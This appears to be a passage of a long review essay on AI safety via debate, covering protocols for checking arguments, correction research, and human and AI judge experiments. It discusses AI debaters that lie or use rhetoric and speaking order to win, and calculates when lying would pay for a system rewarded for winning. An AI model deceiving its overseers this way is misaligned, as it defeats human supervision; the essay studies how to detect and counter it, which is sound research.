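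For ordinary misinformation, the argument for the truth has to meet the stability condition, while the lie does not. The evidence that vaccines don't cause autism would probably pass, because it comes from many studies and would still hold without a few of them. An alibi that holds only if 50 timings are all correct would fail, even if it were true. The protocol also relies on a person to judge the last step correctly. Bob needs well-calibrated estimates too, which may be hard to get for a new rumour on a subject he knows little about.

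### Arguments that no such protocol can check cheaply

The protocol from Li and colleagues, in which Bob samples one of Alice's subclaims, covers the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate with stronger guarantees. The guarantees hold for each question rather than on average, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy can depend on Alice's in complicated ways, which makes training harder.

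Bob also no longer has to judge whether any subclaim is true, only to understand the argument's structure well enough to know how often to pick each one. If Alice's answer is wrong, he has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of following the error at each level. Suppose an argument has three levels, each taking a majority vote over 99 subclaims, with a *ρ* of about 4. Checking everything would take 970,299 judgements, but each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching the error, so a few hundred debates would almost certainly catch it.

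For an argument whose 1,000 steps must all be true, *ρ* is 1,000 and Bob again has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing right. Li and colleagues prove that any protocol, not just theirs, needs on the order of 1,000 checks here if debaters and judges can learn about human judgement only by asking for it. That count includes the honest debater's checks as well as the judge's. Doing better would require some knowledge of how human judgement works internally, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read it like computer code.

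In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) propose a method that uses no second debater but has a similar limit. They doubt that the central claim and the assumption of equally able debaters are realistic. Instead, a single AI proves to a checker that it carried out a task correctly, and the checker verifies a small sample of the human judgements involved. This works if the answer would stay the same even if a small fraction of those judgements were wrong. If the answer depends on every judgement, the checker has to verify them all.

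For at least some robust arguments, catching a lie may not require an opponent, so it wouldn't matter whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Debate is still more flexible, because debaters can develop an argument as they go, while Chen and colleagues' method requires the whole computation to be fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues also suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people. That should help with careless mistakes, but not with a false belief that most of those people share.

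How much this limits debate depends on how many important questions have stable arguments. Li and colleagues are content to reject unstable arguments, but Barnes and Christiano were more pessimistic in 2020. They thought people could trust an argument only if it was small enough to check, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong, and they believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

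The work on prover-estimator debate suggests using computers to check mathematical proofs, where every step matters, and debate to assess conclusions that rest on a lot of noisy evidence. This leaves out arguments that depend on human judgement at every step and fail if any step is wrong. An argument that a complicated plan is safe because none of its 1,000 parts will cause harm could easily be one of these.

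## Do the correction studies apply to a judged debate?

Even a protocol that narrows a dispute to one small step relies on a person to judge that step correctly. The correction studies give reason to doubt that people will, since readers in them often kept using a claim they knew to be false. But unlike a debate judge, those readers were reading a news story, had no particular reason to expect a falsehood in it, and never had to choose between two sides.

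| Feature | Typical correction experiment | Judged debate |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the correction | Several messages | One turn |
| Warning | None | The judge knows that one side may be lying |
| Rival explanation | Usually none | The opponent defends another answer |
| Source of the correction | Police or journalists | An opponent who wants to win |
| Motive to be accurate | Course credit or a flat fee | Depends on how the designers reward judges |
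| Final question | Often open questions about the event | A choice between two answers |

The delay probably matters least. Johnson and Seifert found that people who read a correction immediately after the false claim drew as many inferences from the claim as people who read the correction later. The effect also doesn't depend on a long wait before the questions. In *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, participants answered as soon as they finished the warehouse story, and many still blamed the gas cylinders.

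### A rival answer

Most corrections only say that something is false, but a debate also supplies another answer, which should help a good deal. In one experiment in *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, students first read that the passengers in a minibus accident were elderly. One group later read only that this was wrong, while a second group also read that the passengers were schoolchildren. Asked whether the passengers were young, middle-aged or elderly, 38% of the first group still chose "elderly", compared with 7% of the second group and 2% of people who had never read the false claim.

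Corrections rarely remove a false claim's influence completely, but the same researchers managed it with a story about a burglary. When the correction named the false detail, a stolen minivan, and supplied an alternative, readers mentioned a minivan no more often than people who had never read about one.

Judges can't easily get this benefit by thinking up alternatives themselves. When Johnson and Seifert asked people to do so in a later experiment, the retraction worked no better.

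The honest debater's answer to the question also doesn't always replace the explanation that the lie gave. Suppose the debate is about whether the waterworks company should pay compensation for the dead fish. The honest debater says no and shows that the company never dumped any chemicals. The judge still doesn't know what killed the fish, and that kind of gap leads people to keep relying on a discredited cause. If the question were what killed the fish, the honest debater's answer would fill the gap.

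Many lies leave no such gap when refuted. In a conference paper, Johnson and Seifert reported that people went on using discredited information when it supplied a cause, but not when the story mentioned the same thing only incidentally. A false date or a made-up credential might therefore lose most of its influence once the opponent refutes it.

The experiments also don't show that false claims persist more than true ones. The stories are fiction, and participants believe in the schoolchildren only because they read about them. A dishonest debater who falsely "corrects" a true claim and offers a neat alternative should benefit in the same way. Likewise, a true claim should keep some of its influence after a false refutation, which would protect honest debaters against invented objections. Continued influence would favour liars only if they can invent satisfying explanations more easily than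 honest debaters can find them. That seems likely for some questions, because a liar can choose whichever explanation sounds best.

### Judges who expect a lie

Advance warnings reduce continued influence, and a debate judge has a kind of warning from the start. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) tested warnings with an earlier version of the minibus story. There were 125 students in five equal groups. These are the average numbers of references to elderly passengers, out of a possible 20:

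- 5.06 with no retraction
- 4.04 with a plain retraction
- 3.36 with a retraction and a general warning that reporters don't always double-check facts
- 2.12 with a retraction and a specific warning that explained continued influence and gave two examples
- 2.22 with no warning, but a retraction saying that the passengers were college hockey players

The general warning made a statistically reliable difference only among people who remembered the retraction. A second experiment combined the specific warning with the detail about the hockey players, and the average fell to 1.04, but 17 of the 42 people in that group still referred to elderly passengers at least once. Nobody in a group that read about young hockey players from the beginning did this, so the references came from the false claim.

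People who read the specific warning but never saw a retraction referred to elderly passengers 4.64 times on average, almost as often as unwarned readers, so the warning didn't simply make people distrust everything. This matters for debate because a judge who distrusted every statement would penalise honest debaters too.

Knowing that someone may be lying is closer to the general warning than to the specific one, but designers could easily add the specific warning to a judge's instructions.

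Telling readers about a lie afterwards may help less. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, gave 365 people the warehouse story. Some read only that the closet had held no paint or gas cylinders, while others also read that the original report was an honest mistake or a deliberate lie. People who read no correction referred to the paint and cylinders about three times as often as people who read any of the corrections, but there was no detectable difference between the three corrections. Similarly, Hey and colleagues found that learning late that an accuser was unreliable made no difference to readers. An honest debater may therefore gain little by calling its opponent a liar, unless the rules make the lie decisive.

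A second experiment by Connor Desai and Reimers, with 158 people, gives a reason not to rely too much on the warehouse story. Depending on the type of correction, 50% to 81% of people who read a corrected version of that story remembered the correction but still used the false cause at least once. For a story about a van crash, in which an early report wrongly suggested that the driver had been drinking, the range was 18% to 25%. The two stories had the same structure, and Connor Desai and Reimers could only guess why the results differed so much.

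A debate is worse than the usual experiment in that the correction comes from an interested party. In *Vaccination against misinformation* (Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues, 2022), inoculated participants, who had been prepared in advance to resist misinformation, relied less on a retracted claim when the correction came from a highly credible source. A debate judge has reason to suspect both speakers, and a warning that one of them may be lying doesn't identify which. *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* found that warning people beforehand reduced their reliance on misinformation less than correcting the claim afterwards did.

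### Jurors told to disregard evidence

Jurors resemble debate judges more closely than newspaper readers do, because they hear two sides and have to reach a verdict. Courts sometimes tell jurors to ignore evidence they have already heard, such as hearsay. According to *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, experiments have repeatedly found that mock jurors keep relying on such evidence even when they say they have ignored it.

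Fein, McCloskey and Tomlinson found in 1997 that mock jurors relied less on inadmissible evidence if, right after hearing it, they were given a reason to doubt the motives behind it, such as that newspapers may print biased reports to increase sales or that someone may introduce hearsay to manipulate the jury. In eyewitness memory research, *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* reports that many kinds of warning reduce errors, including warnings that discredit the misleading source, and that they can work even after people have encountered the misinformation. So the evidence on late warnings is mixed, and an honest debater may benefit from immediately explaining what its opponent gains from a claim.

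The results on jurors probably overstate the problem for debate. Inadmissible evidence is often true, and a court may exclude it because of how the police obtained it. A juror who wants to convict the right person then has a reason to use it anyway, whereas a debate judge has no such reason to use a statement they accept is false.

### Motive, ability and discussion

Wanting to think hard doesn't seem enough to overcome continued influence. Hutmacher, Appel and colleagues (2024), in *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change*, studied 355 people and then another 725. Participants read about an Estonian company that let its employees set their own hours. A false report said the company had lost money because people worked late in the evening and were less efficient. The correction attributed the loss to expired supply contracts.

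People who scored higher on a test of logical reasoning changed their attitudes more after the correction. The relationship was weak, and a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 0.15 to 0.17 standard deviations more change. People who said they enjoyed demanding thinking did not change their attitudes significantly more than others. But enjoying thinking is different from having a stake in the answer, and none of these participants were paid more for being right, so it is still unclear how much paying judges for accuracy would help.

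The correction in these experiments gave an alternative cause, and little of the false report's influence remained. In the first experiment, people who read the false report and then its correction were 0.23 standard deviations less favourable to flexible hours than people who never read the report. In the second, the difference was 0.13 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

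Discussion among judges might also help, though the evidence is thin. Chen, Zhong and Li (2024), in *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation*, had 48 people read news stories and then recall them, either alone or in groups of three. Everyone later answered questions individually. For corrected stories, the score for reliance on the original claim averaged 0.57 among people who had worked in groups and 0.71 among those who had worked alone. The groups also remembered the corrections better. A larger second experiment doesn't clearly support the idea that discussion reduces reliance on false claims. The paper says it did, but in the averages it reports, people who worked alone relied on them least.

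### The question at the end

A debate judge only has to choose an answer, which may be easier to get right than an open question about causes.

*Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* randomly gave people either open questions or a list of causes to choose from. In the larger pair of its warehouse experiments, with 323 people, the correction clearly reduced reliance on the false cause only among those who had the list. But in the smaller pair, the plain correction had a significant effect only on answers to the open questions. It is therefore plausible, but not well established, that corrections show a larger effect when people answer closed questions.

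Listing the options also doesn't guarantee that a correction will work. The 38% who called the minibus passengers elderly after a plain correction were answering a multiple-choice question with two other options.

### Rebutting science denial in front of an audience

The closest parallel to a debate is research on public discussions with people who reject established science. Schmid and Betsch published six online experiments in 2019, with 1,773 participants in total. Five were about vaccination against an invented disease called dysomeria, and one was about climate change. In one of the vaccine discussions, a Mr Miller says that nobody should expect people to take a vaccine that isn't 100% safe. For some participants the discussion ended there. For others, an advocate for science, Mr Smith, replied in one of three ways:

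- He gave facts, such as that official laboratories screen every batch.
- He named the rhetorical trick, which here was an impossible expectation, since not even aspirin is 100% safe.
- He did both.

Participants reported their attitudes to vaccination and their intention to get vaccinated before and after the discussion.

Miller did the most damage when nobody answered him. A reply left attitudes about 0.49 standard deviations more favourable than no reply did, and intentions 0.57 more favourable. Giving facts and naming the trick worked about equally well, and combining them had no detectable advantage. Schmid and Betsch found no sign that a reply backfired, even among American conservatives or people with little confidence in vaccines. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, a study of social media, suggests that tone may not matter much either.

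Naming the trick could also make refutation easier than Brandolini's principle suggests. Science deniers tend to use the same five techniques on every topic: fake experts, impossible expectations, conspiracy theories, selective evidence, and misrepresentation or false logic. Schmid and Betsch therefore think an advocate can prepare with only five key messages. An AI trained to win debates might find tricks that aren't on the list, but its opponent could at least prepare for the common ones.

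However, in five of the six experiments, audiences tended to end up less favourable to the scientific position than they had been before the discussion, even when an advocate had replied. If the same happened in AI debates, some judges would do better to decide without hearing the debate.

There are reasons to expect AI debates to go better than this. Participants in the vaccine experiments learned at the start that health authorities recommended the vaccine, so many probably already favored the correct view, and a discussion could easily move them away from it. A debate judge may start out undecided or wrong. Smith also had only one reply, and nobody had to pick a winner.

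Schmid and Betsch advise scientists to take part in such discussions unless refusing would get the event cancelled. The case for AI debate similarly depends on what would happen without it. Adding an opponent should help if an AI is going to argue for a wrong answer anyway, but debate might not help if the alternative is a judge who hears no persuasion from either side. Experiments with AI debaters can test both comparisons directly.

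Another objection to these discussions is that giving two people equal time makes a settled question look open, which critics call false balance. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* describes three experiments that tested two remedies, having the advocates outnumber the deniers and warning the audience beforehand, in mock television discussions based on the dysomeria scenario. Designers of AI debates can't use the first remedy, because they would have to know which side was wrong. An AI debate creates a false balance whenever the evidence is lopsided, and relies on the arguments to correct it.

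### When lingering influence changes a verdict

A refuted claim can keep some of its influence without changing the verdict. Suppose a judge will choose the wrong answer if their belief in a false claim is above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Belief in the claim is 30 among people who never hear it, 70 among people who hear it without a correction, and 40 among people who hear both. The claim keeps a quarter of its influence after the correction, 10 of the 40 points it added. A correction study would report a continued influence effect, but a judge whose belief is 40 still chooses the right answer.

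Now suppose the claim sounds more plausible to begin with, and the three figures are 45, 85 and 55. The lie again adds 40 points and the correction again removes 30. The remaining 10 points take the judge past 50, so the judge chooses the wrong answer.

Let *b* be the judge's belief without the lie and *r* the influence that remains after the refutation. The refuted lie changes a correct verdict to a wrong one when

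*b* < 50 < *b* + *r*.

If *r* is always 10 and *b* is spread evenly from 0 to 100 across many debates, this happens in one debate in ten. But debate is meant for questions that people can't settle on their own, where *b* may often be close to 50. If *b* is spread evenly from 30 to 70, the rate rises to one in four. A small remaining influence that would be harmless on easy questions could therefore cause real harm on the questions debate is meant for.

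The single-flaw rule could prevent much of this damage, because the judge only has to decide whether one statement is false. A judge whose belief in the refuted claim is 40 thinks it is probably false and should vote against the debater who made it, even if the claim still affects the judge's view of the whole answer. At 55, the judge still thinks it is probably true, so the rule doesn't help. A dishonest debater would therefore do best with claims that the judge already half believes. Those may also be the hardest to correct, as real-world claims were in Walter and Murphy's meta-analysis.

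## Do human judges of AI debates move toward the truth?

In two recent experiments, people gave more correct answers after a debate between AI systems than before it. In a third, they did no better than chance. The two positive results don't show that dishonest debaters reliably lose, because a debate can improve on a judge's first guess, or on advice from a single adviser, even if the dishonest debater still wins often.

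### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

The first experiments used reading comprehension. According to Carro and colleagues, Parrish and colleagues found no benefit in 2022 from debates of one or two turns about hard questions on long stories. A year later, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues let the debaters but not the judge read the story, and found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy, where the adviser has no opponent. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used the same arrangement with AI debaters and science-fiction stories, and people judged these debates more accurately than AI models did.

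Debaters in this line of work could support their arguments with verified quotations. A dishonest debater could therefore pick misleading evidence but not invent it, as in the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits. The honest debater could reply by quoting the next sentence. The judge's only disadvantage was not having the text. Anyone with time to read the story could have checked the answer alone, which isn't true of the questions debate is meant for.

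### Disputed claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already disagreed. From 650 candidates they selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views about it and half with sceptical ones. Each judged several claims from a set of 121, on questions such as whether homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones.

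The judge first said whether the claim was true and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. In the debate condition, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing reference material the experimenters had supplied. The judge could question either copy. In the consultancy condition, one copy argued for an answer that was as likely to be wrong as right. After the debate or consultancy, the judge answered again.

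Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies, in which they heard from a single adviser. Debate helped sceptics (62.0% to 69.0%) about as much as mainstream judges (64.2% to 71.1%). But sceptics also improved with consultancy, from 59.3% to 64.3%, so their final accuracy was only 4.7 points higher with debate, which was not a statistically significant difference. Mainstream judges' final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate, about half of it because consultancy made them less accurate.

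Judges' stated confidence was also closer to the truth after debate than after consultancy. The Brier score measures this distance, so lower is better. Someone who is always certain and right scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, only slightly better than always saying 50%, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is clearly worse.

All 896 sessions came from the same 68 people, so they provide weaker evidence than 896 independent sessions would. The sceptics are also a weaker test of how debate affects false beliefs than the label "sceptic" suggests. They started with 62% accuracy on the specific claims, almost the same as the mainstream group, so most of them didn't have to give up a false answer to reach the true one.

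### Judges who begin with a false belief

Carro and colleagues tested false belief more directly, with 507 participants in five experiments. They picked ten scientific and technological developments that many people don't know about. Each participant first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example that humans have or haven't built reliable supersonic aircraft. About half chose the false one. Participants then answered a narrower question, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely funded research into them and gave up.

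In the basic version, each participant then read one debate on the narrower question between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and answered again. In the debate about supersonic flight, the honest debater points out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The dishonest debater replies that no one can ban something that doesn't exist. Participants were instructed not to look anything up, so someone who had never heard of Concorde could only weigh one debater's confident assertion against the other's.

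Accuracy among the 92 people in this version rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among 80 people who questioned a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

The sixteen-point gain probably overstates how much debate helped. The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. With only 92 people, a final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and its nine-point lead over the final consultancy score could easily be due to chance.

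Two other groups also read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with anyone. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, though neither change was significant by itself. Across all three groups, which total 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. This combined gain of about ten points is the better estimate, and it is too large to attribute to chance.

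People who began with the false general belief improved most but still ended up mostly wrong. In the basic version, their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, while the accuracy of those with the true general belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. The first group did not finish above 48% in any version. Carro and colleagues also tested whether the correction had spread by asking 89 people about a different aspect of the topic after the debate. Their accuracy was 58.4%, about the same as in the basic version, but not reliably above chance.

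One weakness affects every version: Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no expert in the relevant fields checked them.

### Where the advantage over a single adviser comes from

Final accuracy mixes judges who started wrong and changed their minds with judges who started right and were talked out of it. The published figures are detailed enough to count each group separately. The debate figures for Carro and colleagues combine the 324 people above.

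| Experiment | Condition | Began wrong, ended right | Began right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 35% | 16% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 41% | 44% |

In both experiments, a single adviser corrected mistaken judges at least as often as a debate did. Debate did better overall because far fewer judges abandoned a right answer in debates. This makes sense, since an adviser who argues for a lie is challenged only in a debate.

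Debate beats a single adviser of this kind mainly by keeping judges who are already right from being misled. That is useful, but the central claim is that debate does more. More than half of the judges who started with the wrong answer kept it, even though an equally capable debater had just argued against it.

### When a lie still wins

For training, what matters is how often the honest debater wins on a given question. Let *s* be the share of judges who start with the right answer, *k* the share of those who keep it, and *c* the share of mistaken judges who switch. The honest debater then wins with probability

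*sk* + (1 − *s*)*c*.

In the COVID-19 experiment, *k* was about 0.85 and *c* was about 0.45. If half the judges start out right, the honest debater wins 65% of the time at those rates, and 59% of the time at the rates from Carro and colleagues (0.84 and 0.35). On questions like these, a system rewarded for winning would win more often by telling the truth.

If only one judge in five starts out right, the honest debater wins 53% of the time at the first set of rates and 45% at the second, so lying is the better strategy at the second. The two debaters win equally often when 13% of judges start out right at the first set of rates, or 31% at the second. The true thresholds are probably higher, because claims that nearly everyone gets wrong are likely to be harder to correct than the ones in these studies.

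### An adviser that picks its own answer

Consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat, because the experimenters make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. In practice, someone who didn't use debate would probably ask the model directly, and current models answer most questions correctly. Researchers use the term "open consultant" for an adviser that chooses which answer to defend.

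The COVID-19 data give a rough idea of how accurate such an adviser would have to be to match debate. Judges ended up right in 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and in 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If those rates held, an adviser that was right 70% of the time would do as well as debate. With one that was right 90% of the time, judges would be right in 79% of sessions, nine points better than with debate. Judges would presumably trust a reliable adviser more, which would help them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

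Recchia and colleagues compared their methods with this tougher standard, and neither method beat it. In their first experiment, 192 people answered questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could chat with an AI model that they knew was usually right. Half first read a short AI-written argument for each answer, which is roughly a debate with one turn per side. Those who read the arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, while the model's own answers were 75% correct.

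Recchia and colleagues report that people who had read both arguments moved less toward the model's answer and were more often right when that answer was wrong. One would hope for this from debate, but the result comes from an exploratory analysis, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers read an AI model's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes per question checking it online. Their confidence in the answer rose even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Several participants said they concluded that the AI was right because they had found nothing to contradict it. Half of the freelancers had AI-written suggestions about what to research, but these made no significant difference. Experts judged that only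 39% of the suggestions for questions the AI got wrong would have been useful.

An opponent in a debate could point to the contradiction that these people missed. Recchia and colleagues didn't test that, but they knew of no published experiment in which any oversight protocol had helped human judges more than a frontier model free to choose its own answer did.

This standard is a little unfair to debate, which is meant to catch a model that is usually right but lies when it matters. When the adviser argued for a falsehood, the judges of COVID-19 claims ended up right 37% of the time, compared with 70% with debate. When it argued for the truth, they did better with the adviser, at 84%. On these figures, debate lowers accuracy by 14 points when the model is honest and raises it by 33 when the model lies. Debate is therefore worth using if the model lies on more than about three questions in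 ten, or if its lies are on questions where a mistake would do much more harm.

### Rhetoric and the order of speaking

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested whether debaters could win through style. The experiment used four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had to stick to the facts of the story, which the judges never read. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and received a 50-cent bonus if they picked the debater who accused the culprit.

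In most of the debates, one side used one of four techniques:

- adding words and supporting detail
- using technical or legal jargon
- relying on a logical fallacy, such as a false choice between two options
- anchoring, which here meant organising later arguments around facts from the opening statement

The techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but only about 75 people saw each one, and none of the effects was statistically significant on its own.

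Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated dialogue only if it moved at least one of six AI judges toward the manipulated side and none away from it, and regenerated the rest. The 8.6 points therefore come from rhetoric that had already swayed at least one AI judge. This is less of a drawback than it may seem, because training would select arguments in a similar way. The researchers also rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches, so the opponent had no chance to answer the new rhetoric by, for example, pointing out a false choice, which is the sort of reply debate depends on.

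Thirty percent of judges noticed the manipulation for themselves and could say afterwards which side had used a technique. They had agreed with that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. But they were no better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%), because the side using the technique was as likely to be right as wrong.

Of the 369 verdicts, 190 (51.5%) were correct. Accuracy was the same in the debates without manipulation, so rhetoric can't explain this poor result. A likelier reason is that Liu and colleagues made the false suspect the innocent person whom readers of the original stories most often blamed. The judges also weighed the evidence badly. In a story about a missing necklace, the telling clue was a set of marks in the carpet, but many judges focused on a colonel's large pockets. Among participants who explained their verdict by physical evidence, 85%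 were right, compared with 25% of those who gave other reasons.

Speaking order seemed to matter more than rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. In the debates without manipulation, the gap was wider, at 75% and 32%.

These figures should be treated with caution because the speaking order never varied within a story. The debater accusing the real culprit always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the second pair may have been harder. Participants who explained their verdicts were right 72% of the time about a missing quarterback, where that debater spoke first, and 29% of the time about a missing briefcase, where that debater spoke second. But the six AI judges did better on the second pair, giving 8 correct verdicts out of 12 on its unmanipulated debates and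 only 5 out of 12 on those of the first pair. Running each debate in both orders, as Kovařík and Carey proposed in 2019, would have separated the effect of speaking order from that of story difficulty. Carro and colleagues did produce every debate in both orders.

### Why the results differ

The judges in these experiments had very different evidence. In the reading-comprehension studies, they started with almost no information but received quotations they could trust. The judges of COVID-19 claims heard arguments with citations and could ask questions. Carro and colleagues' participants read a fixed exchange and could not check any of it. Results were better where judges had something more reliable than a debater's word, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure that this is the reason.

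Liu and colleagues' debaters couldn't state falsehoods. They could only choose which facts to stress and how to interpret them, so even the single-flaw rule would have given the honest debater little help.

Judges' prior beliefs also matter, and the strength of a belief may matter more than its content. In the COVID-19 debates, judges who began with a wrong answer switched to the right one 62% of the time if their confidence was low and 33% of the time if it was high. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief. They were explaining why their AI judges gained so little, but the explanation also fits the human results.

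Finally, the studies measure progress from different starting points. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. recorded judges' answers before the debate, so a gain means judges did better than they would have alone. Liu et al. recorded only the final verdict. Their judges knew nothing about the case beforehand and would presumably have scored about 50% by guessing. Compared with that baseline, their final accuracy suggests the debates taught them very little about who was guilty.

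All three experiments asked judges which answer was right, not which debater had been caught in a falsehood. They also left out the more elaborate rules that researchers designed to make refutation easier. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that recent experiments with people have not used Barnes and Christiano's cross-examination, and calls for new trials of that rule and of prover-estimator debate. The evidence from human judges so far comes from fairly simple debates, with debaters who had not been trained to win.

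### AI models as judges

Irving and colleagues expected AI models to judge most debates during training, so it matters whether models also move toward the truth. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges given prompts describing a particular person's background and beliefs were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without such prompts.

Results were much less consistent when Carro and colleagues had language models judge the debates they had shown to people. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not quite statistically significant), and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so there were more questions on which a debate could confuse them than inform them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also found little benefit on code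 and logic problems when the critic was no better than the judge.

To imitate people with false beliefs, Carro and colleagues also told models what to believe. When the instructions contained the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after it read a debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret, because a model that sticks to a false belief may only be following its instructions.

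### Juries

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. In debate, systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and diverse juries might reduce the risk, according to Carro and colleagues' summary of *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), a theoretical paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata.

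Voting gave the best human results in Carro and colleagues' study. They put existing answers from people who had read the same debate into groups of three, 72 groups in all, and took each group's majority answer. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident people's answers, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Most of this is arithmetic. If each judge is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

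3*p*² − 2*p*³.

For a *p* of 0.59, roughly what single judges achieved, this gives 63%, close to the observed 62.5%. But for a *p* of 0.44 it gives 41%, so voting lowers accuracy when most judges are wrong. Groups in which most members held the false general belief ended at 41.7%. Larger juries increase both effects. With 101 independent judges, a *p* of 0.59 becomes about 97% and a *p* of 0.44 becomes about 11%.

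Weighting votes by confidence, which AISI also proposes to study, works only if confident judges are more often right. In Carro and colleagues' data, 75% of answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct, compared with 61% of all answers. But in the detective study, the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

Group discussion did not improve accuracy. After reading a debate, 127 people discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

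Discussion among AI judges can lead a judge who is right to join a majority that is wrong. Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss each debate, instructing two of them to hold one general belief and the third to hold the opposite. Judges in the minority after the debate were much more likely to change their answer than those in the majority. Minority judges who were right gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while minority judges who were wrong adopted it 17.7% of the time.

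Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge debate's central claim, but the evidence for that is weak. The conversations were among near-identical AI judges, with no debater trying to deceive anyone, and the difference was not significant once the analysis accounted for the judges' confidence. In panels that mixed different models and personas, the difference was reversed, with 18.7% giving up the correct answer and 25.8% adopting it.

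Diversity among judges helps to the extent that it makes their errors less alike. Carro and colleagues drew their human voters from a sample in which about half held the true general belief, so the voters' errors often cancelled out. Errors that most of a jury shared would not cancel out, no matter how many judges it had.

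## Does truth persuade better than falsehood when speakers are equally able?

People who argue for truth and falsehood in public are rarely evenly matched. Duane Gish was a far more practised debater than Carlson Chambliss, and the fact-checks of election rumours in 2022 typically came out four days late. When a falsehood wins in such cases, it is hard to tell whether the truth was harder to argue for or its defender was just at a disadvantage.

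Researchers can remove most of these differences by randomly assigning people to hear the same AI model argue for either the truth or a falsehood. The model has the same knowledge, fluency and time in both cases. If truth has an advantage of its own, perhaps because better evidence supports it or because people notice bad arguments, the model should shift people's beliefs more when it argues for the truth. The comparison is imperfect because developers train models to be honest, so a model may argue weakly for a falsehood or refuse to argue for it.

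### The same model on both sides of a conspiracy theory

Early work tested only arguments against conspiracy theories, not arguments for them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. The drop in the first experiment had not faded two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false.

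*Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes inconsistent screening of participants and a coding error that added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data. The main analyses now included 2,044 people, and belief still fell by about 20% on average. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

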